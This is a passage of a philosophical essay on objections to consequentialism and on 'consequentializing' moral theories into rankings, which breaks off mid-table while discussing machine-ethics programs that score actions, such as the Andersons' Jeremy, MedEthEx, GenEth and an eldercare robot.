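In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave a different account of where utilitarians go wrong. A sensible person puts up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, and the same person has both the discomfort and the benefit. Rawls thought utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone's gains and losses belonged to one life, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons.

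Suppose one policy would give Ann and Ben 10 units of welfare each, while another would give Ann 25 and Ben nothing. The second has the higher total, 25 to 20, but Ann's gain does not compensate Ben. A utilitarian can accept this and give more weight to gains for the badly off, for example by taking the square root of each person's welfare before adding. The equal policy then scores about 6.3 and the unequal one 5. This method still ranks outcomes by their value, so Rawls's objection counts against simply adding up welfare but does not refute claim A.

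Nozick went further and denied that there is any social entity whose good could make up for what an individual loses, so using Ben to benefit society just means using him to benefit other people. Mack likewise ties our distinctness as individuals to Nozick's side constraints. But the five people whom the murderers are about to kill also have separate lives, and each of them could complain if we let it happen. The separateness of persons explains why the sixth person gets nothing in return for her death, but not why her complaint should defeat theirs. Nozick needs something like inviolability to explain that. Anyone who refuses to set one person's loss against other people's gains must also explain why a rescuer who can save either five people or one should save the five. In 1977 John Taurek accepted that numbers alone give no reason to save the five, and said he would toss a coin.

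### Integrity

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams considered the matter from the point of view of the person who has to act. He described George, an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. In Williams's other case, Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. If Jim shoots one of them himself, the captain will free the rest, and the villagers are begging him to agree. A utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot.

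Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong about George but probably right about Jim. His main objection was to how the utilitarian reaches these answers. Consequentialism implies what he called negative responsibility. If Jim knows that refusing will lead to a worse outcome than shooting, he is responsible for that outcome, even though a soldier would do the killing. The utilitarian also counts George's opposition to the weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, so George has to give it up whenever other people's plans tip the total against it. Williams found it absurd to ask this of someone who has built his life around a conviction. He thought it would cut George off from his own actions, and in that sense attack his integrity.

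A utilitarian might add George's distress to the calculation. Williams replied that if taking the job is best, distress about taking it is irrational by utilitarian standards. He added that a utilitarian who counts irrational distress would also have to count the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the sight of a harmless minority, and might end up in favour of removing the minority. George, moreover, refuses because he thinks the work is wrong, not to avoid feeling bad.

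A stronger utilitarian reply separates the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure. People with deep commitments may do more good over a lifetime than people who calculate, so a utilitarian can be glad that George is the sort of man who refuses and still hold that he ought to have accepted. Williams doubted that a utilitarian could keep the two separate. He argued that, for a utilitarian, we ask which act is right in order to decide what to do, so if the right act is the one with the best consequences, the agent ought to ask which act that is. This doesn't seem to follow. An insomniac knows that the best thing he can do is fall asleep, but also that he is less likely to do so if he keeps checking whether he has.

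The appeal to integrity has a weakness, since a cruel man can also build his life around a conviction. If we should respect George's commitment, it must be partly because of what he is committed to. Williams conceded that the villagers have no interest in Jim's integrity, and he denied that Jim could answer them by saying it was none of his business. The remaining objection applies to more than welfare, because George would be no better off if the total he had to promote included beauty and knowledge. It counts against theories that let him act only on an impersonal ranking, but not against a theory that lets him give extra weight to his own projects.

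### How much morality may demand

Scheffler (1994) defends a theory of that kind in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, a revised edition of his 1982 book. It includes an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to give one's own projects more weight than they would have in an impersonal total. Suppose the prerogative lets a woman multiply her own costs by five. If a donation would cost her 10 units and bring other people 40, she may keep the money, because 5 × 10 is more than 40. If it would bring them 60, she has to give it. She may always give more than she has to.

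The prerogative also addresses the complaint that maximising requires too much of people. By a maximiser's standard, the volunteer who worked until dark after the flood still did wrong. A woman who gives a tenth of her income to a good medical charity usually does wrong too, because she could do more good by giving another tenth than by keeping it. Maximising also leaves almost no room for acts beyond duty. In 1958 J. O. Urmson described a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. We admire him for doing more than anyone could have required, which makes no sense if the best available act is always a duty.

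Satisficers answer by lowering the requirement, but Scheffler's proposal has the advantage of linking the permission to what the agent would lose. Kagan objected that if the woman may let strangers lose 40 units to save herself 10, the same permission seems to let her inflict a loss of 40 on them to gain 10. To block this we need a constraint against harming, and Scheffler could find no defence of constraints comparable to his defence of the prerogative.

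David Sobel argued in 2007 that the objection that morality demands too much is weaker than it looks. If the woman keeps her money, a patient may die for want of treatment, so a lenient morality also places a heavy burden on someone. We notice her burden but not his because we already think that what a theory requires people to give up matters more than what it allows them to suffer. Anyone who says that maximising value is too demanding therefore needs an independent argument for that distinction. Even with such an argument, the objection applies only to the requirement to do the most good possible. The objector could still hold that value is the only source of moral reasons and that people may sometimes do less good than they can.

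### Whether an outcome can simply be good

Many opponents of consequentialism accept that an outcome with fewer deaths or fewer violations is better. Foot thought that anyone who grants this will find constraints paradoxical. In her 1985 essay, she traced consequentialism's appeal to the idea of the better outcome and questioned that idea. According to an obituary from the University of Oxford, she challenged consequentialists to say what it means for a state of affairs to be "good, period". A harvest can be good for farmers, and news can be good from a patient's point of view, but it is unclear what it would mean for the whole state of the world to be good from nobody's point of view and for no purpose.

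Foot thought the phrase does have a use within morality. Voorhoeve describes her as returning it to its everyday use, which is to say what a benevolent person should want. If a rescuer can reach only one of two parties of travellers, a benevolent rescuer should want to save the larger. But benevolence is not the only virtue, and justice limits what a benevolent person may pursue. Foot thought it impermissible to kill one person to save five, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* confirm. A benevolent person wants fewer people to die, but he does not want a killing that prevents other killings, whether he or someone else would carry it out. So when he refuses to kill the one, he is not choosing the worse state of affairs in any sense that he has to accept. A consequentialist who insists that he is choosing it is using the words in a sense that comes from her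 own theory.

Scheffler gave three reasons for doubt. First, we seem to understand someone who says that violating a person's rights would produce better results overall, and that is often why a decision is hard. Second, the puzzle about constraints remains even if we don't mention states of affairs, since we can still ask why it is wrong to act so that fewer violations occur. Third, if the consequentialist's question made no sense, it would be hard to explain why it troubles people who reject consequentialism, including Foot.

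The first of these is the strongest, and Foot had already withdrawn the explicit claim that the phrase has no meaning in such cases. She could resist the second by saying that the number of violations matters only if fewer would be better, which is the comparison she rejects. Her challenge still requires anyone who ranks outcomes to say from which standpoint, and for what purpose, one is better than another. It counts against every theory that ranks complete outcomes, whatever goods the theory includes. A theory that derives duties from the virtues can agree with Foot and still base those duties on value, since benevolence and justice are good qualities in a person.

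### Promoting a value and honouring it

Philip Pettit, who defends consequentialism, separates two ways of responding to a value. People promote a value when they act so that there is as much of it as possible, and honour it when they live by it in their own conduct, even if there will then be less of it overall. A pacifist who refuses to fight in a war that would prevent two later wars is honouring peace, while someone who fights to prevent the later wars is promoting it. Consequentialists hold that people should promote every value. Opponents of consequentialism hold that people should honour some values, whether or not that promotes them. The two sides may therefore agree about which things are good.

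T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that promoting a value is often not the main way to respond to it, and friendship is his clearest example. A man who betrays one friend to make several new ones does not show how much he values friendship. Someone who values it sees reasons to be loyal to her friends, look after their interests and spend time with them. She may also be pleased when other people have friends, and sometimes help them find some, but that is a minor part of valuing friendship.

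Pettit replies that promoting values is simpler than honouring them. Everyone agrees that some values call for promotion, since nobody thinks we should honour the relief of pain and not care how much pain there is. The consequentialist needs only this response, while her opponent needs both and must explain which values call for which. A promoter can also be a good friend, because she can see that people who constantly calculate do not keep their friends, and so stop calculating. This explains why she is loyal in practice, but Scanlon's point was about what the value of friendship gives her reason to do. If betraying one friend would create two better friendships, she has to regard her loyalty as a useful habit that has misfired, whereas most people would say it was the right response to her friend. Pettit is still right to ask for an account of which values call for honouring, and Scanlon's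 example does not supply one.

A broad form of claim A can also answer several of the earlier objections if it allows values to be honoured as well as promoted. Orsi notes that someone can count promise-keeping as good and still hold that it should be respected rather than promoted. The woman who keeps her word to Edward would then be responding to a value, and so would the surgeon who leaves the healthy man alone. Orsi leaves open whether such a theory would be as strong against consequentialism as Ross's.

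Scanlon's account of value itself is harder to reconcile with claim A. To call a thing valuable, he thought, is to say that it has other properties that give us reasons to respond to it in certain ways. If a seaside resort is pleasant, for example, that is a reason to go there, and its being good does not add a second reason. On this account, only those other properties can make an act right. A holder of claim A can answer that "value" is just a convenient name for having such properties. But one of them is the fact that the woman promised, which gives her a reason to help Edward and gives the rest of us a reason to approve when she does. Keeping the promise then counts as valuable because she has reason to keep it, and Ross could accept claim A in that sense without changing his mind about what she owes Edward.

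## Whether every moral theory can be restated as a ranking by value

A consequentialist who agrees with Ross that the woman should keep her promise to Edward can still rank outcomes if she changes the ranking. If every outcome in which the woman keeps her promise ranks above every outcome in which she breaks it, the act with the best outcome is again the right one. Philosophers call this consequentializing, which means restating a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts on acts. If this works for every moral theory, the cases of the promise and the surgeon count only against particular rankings, not against claim A, and a designer could turn any morality into scores for a machine.

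### How to turn verdicts into a ranking

James Dreier's simple method, in *Structures of normative theories* (1993), is to count the features of an action that matter under a theory as consequences of the action. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. The method requires defining consequences broadly enough to include the act itself.

Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the recipe with a believer who thinks murder is wrong because God forbids it in the Ten Commandments. The restated theory ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which she breaks one, and murder is wrong because its outcome ranks lower. The two theories agree about every act but give different reasons.

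Portmore also describes a mechanical version of the recipe, which he calls the Footian Procedure:

1. List the acts open to the agent.
2. Use the original theory to sort them into permissible and impermissible.
3. Rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible one.
4. If the theory treats some acts as morally better than others, put their outcomes in the same order.

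Suppose the designer of the pill robot believes that the patient's right to refuse rules out both reminding her and telling the doctor. He scores accepting the refusal at 1 and the other two actions at 0, so the robot accepts the refusal. The scores make the robot do what he thinks is right, but he had to decide what was right before he could assign them.

Portmore's *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), as quoted in *Going Algorithmic*, claims that any "remotely plausible" nonconsequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts. The hardest case is a constraint that forbids an act even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind.

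### One killing against five

In an invented case, Clara can prevent five people from each killing someone, but only by killing someone herself. The table gives her scores for this case and two variations.

| Killings if she refrains | How she counts killings | She kills | She refrains | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, by others | Each counts once | −1 | −5 | Kill |
| Five, by others | Her own count tenfold | −10 | −5 | Refrain |
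| Eleven, by others | Her own count tenfold | −10 | −11 | Kill |
| Five, her own, later | Her own count tenfold | −10 | −50 | Kill |
| Five, her own, later | Only what she does now counts tenfold | −10 | −5 | Refrain |

An impartial count favours killing, as it did in the surgeon case in the last section. But if a killing by Clara herself counts ten times as much, she should refrain, which is what most people think.

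The tenfold weight can't be a fact about Clara's killings that everyone has to accept. If it were, a bystander who could stop her only by killing somebody would compare −1 with −10 and conclude that he should kill. Mark Schroeder makes this point in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’* (2007) with three potential murderers, Franz, Hans and Jens. Each is under the same constraint, so each needs a ranking in which his own murders are worse than the other two men's put together. No single ranking can do this for all three, so each man needs his own. Value that differs in this way from one agent to another is called agent-relative.

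The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defended such rankings in papers from 1982 and 1983, under the name "evaluator relativity". He asked why Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband and killer, as from that of someone uninvolved. Portmore justifies the extra weight by saying that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, so a man should blame himself more for breaking one promise than for letting two other people break theirs.

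Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, agrees that Sen found something important but places it in the theory of practical reasoning, not the theory of value. On that view, the tenfold weight measures the strength of Clara's reason not to kill rather than how bad her killing would be. The arithmetic stays the same, but it no longer supports claim A, because the weight that determines the result isn't a value.

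The weight also has a limit. The two scores tie at ten killings by others, and at eleven Clara should kill. Some defenders of constraints will accept such a limit, and Schroeder allows that Franz perhaps should murder to prevent a million murders. But special responsibility does not explain why the limit should be ten instead of a hundred or a million. Whoever picks the number has to judge how many killings would justify one, and the ranking was supposed to supply that judgement.

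A different problem arises if all the killings would be Clara's own. Kamm's bomber can stop his bomb from killing five people only by killing a sixth. If each killing he commits counts tenfold, killing the sixth person scores −10 and letting the bomb kill five scores −50, so he should kill. Kamm says he may not. To match Kamm's verdict, the bomber's ranking must also be relative to time, so that the killing he would commit now counts tenfold and the deaths from what he did yesterday count once each. Schroeder notes that Louise (2004), in *Relativity of Value and the Consequentialist Umbrella*, and Michael Smith both make value relative to times as well as agents.

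This corrects the verdict but creates another odd result. Suppose the man finds a stranger's bomb beside his own, also set to kill five people, and has time to disarm only one. If his past acts count no more than a stranger's, the two choices tie, though many people would say he should disarm his own. Giving deaths from his past acts a weight of 1.5 would break the tie. He would still be forbidden to kill the sixth person, because letting his own bomb kill five would score −7.5, which is better than the −10 for killing the sixth. The ranking now has three weights, each chosen to match a verdict. Portmore leaves open whether a consequentialist can plausibly explain why someone must not violate a constraint to reduce the number of his own violations.

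### What an absolute ban needs

No finite weight can reproduce the view that an act is wrong however much is at stake. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) gives a rough translation of an absolute constraint against lying, in which each agent assigns infinite negative value to her own lies. If she knows what her acts will bring about and can avoid lying, she never lies to prevent other people's lies, however many there are, because her own lie is worse than any finite loss.

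It works badly under risk, where the scoring formula multiplies each outcome's value by its probability. Any probability above zero, multiplied by minus infinity, is still minus infinity. Suppose a judge gives infinite disvalue to punishing an innocent person. If there is one chance in a million that the defendant is innocent, convicting him scores minus infinity, and she must let him go whatever he is likely to do next. If every option carries some risk of punishing an innocent person, they all score minus infinity, so a risk of one in a million ties with a risk of one in two. (A lexical ordering, in which she compares the risks first and everything else only if they tie, would separate those two but would still never let her convict when she could avoid the risk by acquitting.)

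She could use a very large finite number instead. If punishing an innocent person scores −1,000,000 and freeing a guilty one scores −10, she should convict when the chance of innocence is below roughly one in 100,000. That seems a reasonable way to run a court. But by the same scoring, she should also knowingly punish an innocent person to prevent a harm scored at −1,000,001, so the ban on punishing the innocent is not absolute.

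Or she could keep the infinite disvalue and ignore small risks, say those below one in 1,000. Suppose she hears 1,000 unrelated cases, each with a one in 2,000 chance that the defendant is innocent. This rule lets her convict in every one. But the chance that she punishes at least one innocent person is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent, so she would have to refuse if someone asked her to approve all 1,000 convictions at once.

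These problems don't show that absolute bans are mistaken. Someone who accepts such a ban may think it forbids only knowingly punishing the innocent, and that other principles govern risk. But the infinite score doesn't capture that ban, because the formula also applies the score to every small chance of punishing an innocent person.

Risk is also one of the main reasons to consequentialize. Seth Lazar does so to apply decision theory, which works with scores and probabilities, to a morality of duties. He takes the verdicts for cases where the agent knows everything, builds a ranking from them, and uses it to work out what she should do when she is uncertain. He needs more than an order for this. Suppose outcome A ranks above B, and B above C. Scores of 10, 9 and 1 fit that order, and so do 10, 2 and 1. An even chance of A or C is worth 5.5 either way, which is less than B by the first set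 of scores and more by the second. A theory that only sorts acts into right and wrong can't help fix the gaps between scores, unlike one that includes how much worse one act is than another.

### Theories that resist the translation

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, tries to make consequentializing as easy as possible and argues that it still fails for some theories. He ignores the question of what explains what, and asks only for a ranking whose best outcomes always match the right acts. He treats a moral theory as a rule that picks out the permissible options for any agent choosing among any finite set of possible worlds. He then proves that a single complete ranking can reproduce the rule exactly when three conditions hold:

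- Any two agents choosing among the same worlds have the same permissible options.
- Every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any other choice that includes x.

Constraints violate the condition about agents, since Clara and a bystander ought to choose differently between the same two worlds. Brown considers the reply that everyone ought to maximise the same thing, the good relative to the agent, just as two runners both aim to win the race though each would have to beat the other. He answers that such a theory gives everyone no single good to maximise. Clara's choices depend only on how her options compare for her, and Ben's on how his compare for him, so nothing settles whether one world is better for Clara than another is for Ben. Many different overall rankings would therefore fit the same verdicts. This is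 a good objection to the claim that everyone ought to promote "the good". It matters less to someone who accepts one ranking per person, and a scorer that chooses for one agent never has to compare how good worlds are for different agents.

The condition that at least one option is always permissible excludes moral dilemmas, in which whatever a person does is wrong. Suppose somebody believes that violating a right is always wrong, and that a person can face a choice in which every option violates one. Any complete ranking of finitely many outcomes has at least one at the top, so at least one act will count as right. Martin Peterson has suggested a ranking that runs in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, so that every act has a better alternative. This would reproduce the dilemma, but a mechanism that gives each act a number could not represent it, because numbers cannot be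 ranked in a circle. Dreier responds that theories with dilemmas are implausible anyway. Jussi Suikkanen's *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* (2020) describes at least five ways to construct a consequentialist version of such theories.

Satisficing violates the remaining condition, which is the least obvious. In Brown's example, an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best available act would produce. Suppose the options are worth 100, 80 and 120. The threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. Now replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60. The threshold falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right. No fixed ranking can give both results, because it would have to put the option worth 100 above the option worth 80 in the first choice and level with it in the second.

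Permissions to favour oneself cause similar trouble. Suppose a man in moderate pain has two painkillers and needs both for relief, while two strangers in the same pain need only one each. Most people think he may either take the painkillers or give them away. With a single ranking, both acts are permissible only if they tie, and a slight change in the strangers' pain would break the tie. Portmore therefore discusses a theory with two rankings. One counts only the good of other people, and the other counts everyone's good but gives the agent's own ten times the weight. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, giving the painkillers away scores 2 on the first ranking and taking them scores 0. On the second, giving them away scores 2 and taking them scores 10, so he may do either. This is the right verdict, but a mechanism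 that follows this theory needs two scores for each act and a further rule for choosing when more than one act is permissible.

Brown thinks these limits help consequentialism. If every moral theory were consequentialist, calling an act right because it maximises the good would mean only that it is right. A consequentialism that rules out dilemmas is at least a claim that someone could deny. But the more a defender of claim A relativises value to agents, times and the other available options, the fewer theories her claim excludes.

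### What "good relative to me" means

Mark Schroeder asks what it means for a killing by Clara to be worse relative to her than five killings by other people. Suppose someone proposed that each of us ought to bring about the most of what is "orange relative to" us, where this phrase stands for whatever relation makes the theory give correct verdicts. Nobody would find the theory attractive. Schroeder argues that "good relative to" is no better unless we understand it independently of the theory, in a way that connects it with ordinary goodness.

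"Good relative to" a person can't mean "good for" that person, because keeping a promise may be bad for the person who keeps it even when the theory has to rank keeping it higher relative to her. It can't mean "good in her opinion" either. If five killings really are worse than one, Clara would have to be mistaken about this to do the right thing.

Portmore answers that one outcome is better than another relative to Clara if she ought to prefer it. We seem to understand that idea. Dreier points out that it is fitting for him to prefer his children's safety to that of yours, and for you to prefer the reverse. Schroeder objects that, on the same account, one outcome would be simply "better" than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and everyone includes Clara. So if one killing is better than five, Clara ought to prefer one killing, and it can't be worse relative to her.

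Portmore can avoid this by saying that the better outcome overall is the one a person ought to prefer from an impartial standpoint, which need not be the standpoint Clara should take when she acts. This seems to answer the charge that agent-relative value is meaningless, but it does not give Portmore everything he wanted. Many people are drawn to consequentialism by the thought that it can't be wrong to do what is better overall, and Clara still does wrong if she does that. Anyone who already found her constraint paradoxical will still find it paradoxical.

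### Whether the ranking explains anything

Suppose someone asks the pill robot's designer why the robot should accept the refusal, and he answers that accepting it has the highest score. If asked why, he has to say that he scored it that way because it was the only permissible action. The score records his verdict but doesn't justify it. E. F. Carritt raised a similar objection in 1928, and the last section described Ross's version, that a kept promise is good because there was a duty to keep it.

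The recipe also works in other directions. A Kantian might hold that an act is right when it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add that an act shows such respect exactly when it maximises pleasure, we get a Kantian theory with all of Bentham's verdicts, but nobody would conclude that Bentham was a Kantian. So matching verdicts can't establish that value is what makes acts right.

Dreier accepted in 2011 that theories with the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This answers the objection that the translation gets the explanation backwards, since on his view both versions express the same explanation. But it makes claim A much less interesting, because someone who holds that value settles what we ought to do would then disagree with Ross only about vocabulary.

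Portmore wants more than a change of notation, so instead of relying on the mechanical procedure, he starts with judgements about what people ought to prefer and what they ought to do, and revises both until they fit together. He argues that we can make the judgements about preference independently. If a man named Sergio can rescue only one of two groups from drowning, we may think that he should save the larger group, but that a father whose daughter is in the smaller group ought to prefer that Sergio save hers. The ranking is also more than a record of verdicts, because judgements about preference can count against a verdict. If a theory implies that it is morally better for a parent to turn in a daughter to the police, but we think the parent ought to prefer not to, one of the two has to change, and it may be the verdict.

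This answers the charge of circularity well, but it may not give the correct explanation. In a case Christopher Howard used in 2021, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The obvious reason not to kill him is that he is a person and you may not use him in this way. Howard objected that, on Portmore's kind of theory, the reason would be your own preference for keeping your hands clean. Stephen Emet's *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* (2010) had already argued that such restrictions can't belong to a theory that grounds all reasons for action in value.

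Portmore replies that a reason can come from the victim through a preference you ought to have. Because you owe the sixth man respect, you ought to prefer not to use him as a mere means. The outcome in which you refrain therefore ranks higher for you, which makes killing him wrong. This is consistent, but the steps about preference and ranking seem unnecessary. If the respect you owe him settles what you should prefer about your own conduct, it seems enough to settle that you shouldn't kill him.

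Portmore thinks the step through preference is needed because whenever we act on purpose we aim at some end, and it would be odd if we weren't permitted to do what best achieves the ends we ought to have. The parent with the guilty daughter is a hard case for him. Many people would say that she should turn her daughter in, and that there would be nothing wrong with her wishing she weren't doing it. If they are right, what she ought to do differs from what she ought to prefer, and a ranking by preference can't explain her duty.

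Hurley (2022), in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, thinks consequentializing shows why so many people are not consequentialists. In his view, consequentialists are distinguished by a restriction on how values may explain what is right, and the debate should be about whether that restriction is plausible. If he is right, the broad form of claim A can be true even if consequentializing explains nothing.

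### Copying somebody's perspective

Claim B requires only that the scores pick out the right acts. But scores built from verdicts cover only the cases the designer has already judged. A general rule such as "her own killings count tenfold" also covers new cases, but it may get them wrong. For example, it would favor her killing one person to prevent eleven killings by others, which is arguably the wrong result.

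Agent-relative value also makes it harder to say what it means for a machine to score actions from someone's perspective. Suppose Clara counts each promise she breaks as ten times worse than one broken by anyone else, and her software assistant adopts her ranking unchanged. The assistant should then break nine promises of its own to stop her breaking one, because its nine score −9 and her one scores −10. Clara would not break nine promises to stop someone else breaking one. To behave as she would in its place, the assistant has to give the extra weight to its own promises instead of hers. The designer has to decide which promises get the extra weight, and the two options can lead to opposite choices.

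Machines that each follow their own ranking can also undermine each other's aims. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people who all follow an agent-relative morality may together do worse by its own standards. For example, two care robots might each count their own patient's welfare double. Each can give either 10 units of welfare to its own patient or 15 to the other robot's patient. Each values the first option at 20 and the second at 15, so it helps its own patient, and both patients get 10. If each had helped the other's patient, both patients would have got 15. By either robot's ranking, that outcome is worth 45, compared with 30 for the one they produced.

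## Machines that score actions with values written in by people

The two care robots in the last section left both patients worse off than they needed to be, but anyone who read their rankings could have worked out why. Builders of such machines give this openness as one of their main reasons for scoring actions. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built several of the best-known examples. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) wanted a theory under which no act is both right and wrong and every dilemma has an answer. It also had to be practical to follow and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They argued that a program could follow a theory like Bentham's at least as well as a person with the same information, because it calculates exactly, can treat everyone impartially and can consider every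 option. They also expected the work to benefit ethics, because programmers have to settle details that philosophers can leave vague.

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, added that people can audit a written principle and trace each of the machine's choices to the cases behind it. They thought ethicists were more likely to agree about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let a machine decide.

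These are good reasons to prefer written scores to a collection of special rules, but they don't make the scores correct. Even an impartial program makes the same mistake every time if one of its weights is wrong.

### Adding up pleasure

The simplest of these machines is Jeremy, a program by Anderson and colleagues that follows Bentham's theory. The user names each person an action affects and picks one of five descriptions of the effect, from "very pleasurable" (2) to "very displeasurable" (−2). The user also says whether the effect is very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results for each action and displays the action with the highest total, or several if they tie.

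In an invented example, a woman can spend the evening with her father or go to a concert with a friend. Her father would very likely find a visit very pleasurable (2 × 0.8 = 1.6), and she is somewhat likely to find it somewhat displeasurable (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5), so the visit scores 1.1. She would very likely find the concert very pleasurable (2 × 0.8 = 1.6), her friend is somewhat likely to find it somewhat pleasurable (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), and her father would very likely find her absence somewhat displeasurable (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), so the concert scores 1.3 and Jeremy recommends it. But the recommendation depends on how she describes her father's disappointment. If she calls it "very" instead of "somewhat" displeasurable, the concert's score drops to 0.5 and Jeremy recommends the visit.

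The scale also stops at 2. Agony and a very unpleasant afternoon both count as "very displeasurable", so Jeremy scores letting one person suffer agony (−1.6) as better than spoiling the afternoons of two others (−3.2). A fuller version of the formula helps by also multiplying by how long the feeling lasts, but an hour of agony would still count for no more than an hour of something very unpleasant.

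Jeremy's builders rejected the theory for a different reason. They tested it against intuition and thought it failed, because it can permit killing one person to save five. They kept the idea that the strength of an effect, its duration and the number of people affected all matter, and used it to score duties instead of pleasure.

### Learning how duties trade off

Anderson and colleagues thought Ross's list of duties was a better starting point, but Ross left conflicts between duties to each person's judgement. They objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. Their solution was to collect cases where ethicists agree on the answer, have a program find a principle that fits them, and revise the principle when it gets a new case wrong.

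They tried this in MedEthEx, a program that advises on a dilemma much like the pill robot's. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx scores both actions on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The builders trained it on four cases. Each cell of the table gives the number for trying again, then the number for accepting.

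| Refusal | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +2 | Accept |
| A man refuses a drug that would ease a passing virus because of a false rumour about its safety | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Accept |
| A man with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is well and refuses chemotherapy | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
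| A depressed man refuses simple surgery on a large facial growth | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |

Accepting a patient's refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the decision is fully the patient's own, and +1 if ignorance, illness or pressure has affected it. Harm and benefit each have three levels and autonomy has two, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

MedEthEx subtracts one action's scores from the other's and looks for rules that fit the right answers but not the same answers reversed. It found four. It prefers an action to the alternative if at least one of these is true of it:

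- It is at least 3 better on autonomy.
- It is no more than 1 worse on preventing harm, 3 worse on doing good and 1 worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 1 better on preventing harm and no more than 2 worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 3 better on doing good and no more than 2 worse on autonomy.

Under the four rules, the health worker should try again when the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose a large benefit. Otherwise she should accept it. This policy is sensible, and the rules cover all 18 cases.

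The program generalised very little in learning 18 answers from four. If it is right to accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient will probably die, it is also right when less is at stake, which settles eight more cases. The same reasoning settles another four. Only two of the fourteen new answers go further than this. They concern refusals that aren't fully autonomous and would lead to harm, where treatment would do nothing for the patient's quality of life. The program's answer is to try again, which seems right.

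The builders used rules because they thought a weighted sum could not express how the duties interact. Two of the training cases show why. Let the weights on preventing harm, doing good and autonomy be x, y and z. In the antibiotic case, accepting is 4 worse on harm, 4 worse on good and 3 better on autonomy, so for accepting to win,

3z > 4x + 4y, which means z > 4/3 × (x + y)

In the chemotherapy case, trying again is 2 better on harm, 2 better on good and 2 worse on autonomy. For trying again to win,

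2x + 2y > 2z, which means z < x + y

A fully autonomous refusal has to outweigh even the patient's life, while a much smaller harm has to outweigh a partly autonomous refusal. No positive weights satisfy both requirements, because the step from +1 to +2 is too small to allow both.

But the problem is partly the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 2 on preventing harm, 1 on doing good and 1.5 on autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. So a sum can reproduce these verdicts, but MedEthEx shows that it needs scores whose spacing is meaningful. A designer who wrote down 1 for "partly" and 2 for "fully" had no reason to think that one was half of the other. The rules mostly depend on where the boundaries fall, so rough scores affect them less.

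The hardest question in these cases is whether the refusal is the patient's own, and someone has to answer it before the program can start. Users of MedEthEx answer questions to help set the levels, but the program can't determine whether a religious belief is a settled conviction or the result of pressure from the man's family.

### From advice to a robot's next action

Anderson and Anderson later built GenEth, which applies the same method to any kind of dilemma and starts without a list of duties. If an ethicist enters two cases with the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags the contradiction. The ethicist must then add a duty that distinguishes the cases or score an existing duty on a finer scale.

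One of the Andersons' examples is a car that may take control from its driver. GenEth learned a principle with five clauses from six cases. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in the lane, and under another, if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. If a pedestrian steps out and the next lane is empty, swerving is better at preventing harm and staying is better at keeping to the lane, so the principle ranks each action above the other. The Andersons accepted that six cases could not cover everything and expected more cases to refine the principle. Adding the pedestrian case would require GenEth to limit the lane clause, but somebody has to think of the case first.

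They also put a principle of this kind into a prototype on Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds people to take their medication. An overseer enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The robot uses these values to raise or lower its duty scores as time passes, so a reminder that could wait at noon may become urgent by evening.

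*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes the fullest version, a value-driven eldercare robot with six possible actions and seven duties. The robot represents its situation as ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low. A decision tree, which the program built from an ethicist's examples, uses these facts to score every action on every duty. The robot then ranks the actions using a learned principle of ten clauses and performs the top one.

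In their example, the robot has a full battery and has reminded a patient to take her medication, but she has refused. The table leaves out two duties on which every action scores 0 and adds a plain total for comparison.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy | Total | Robot's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
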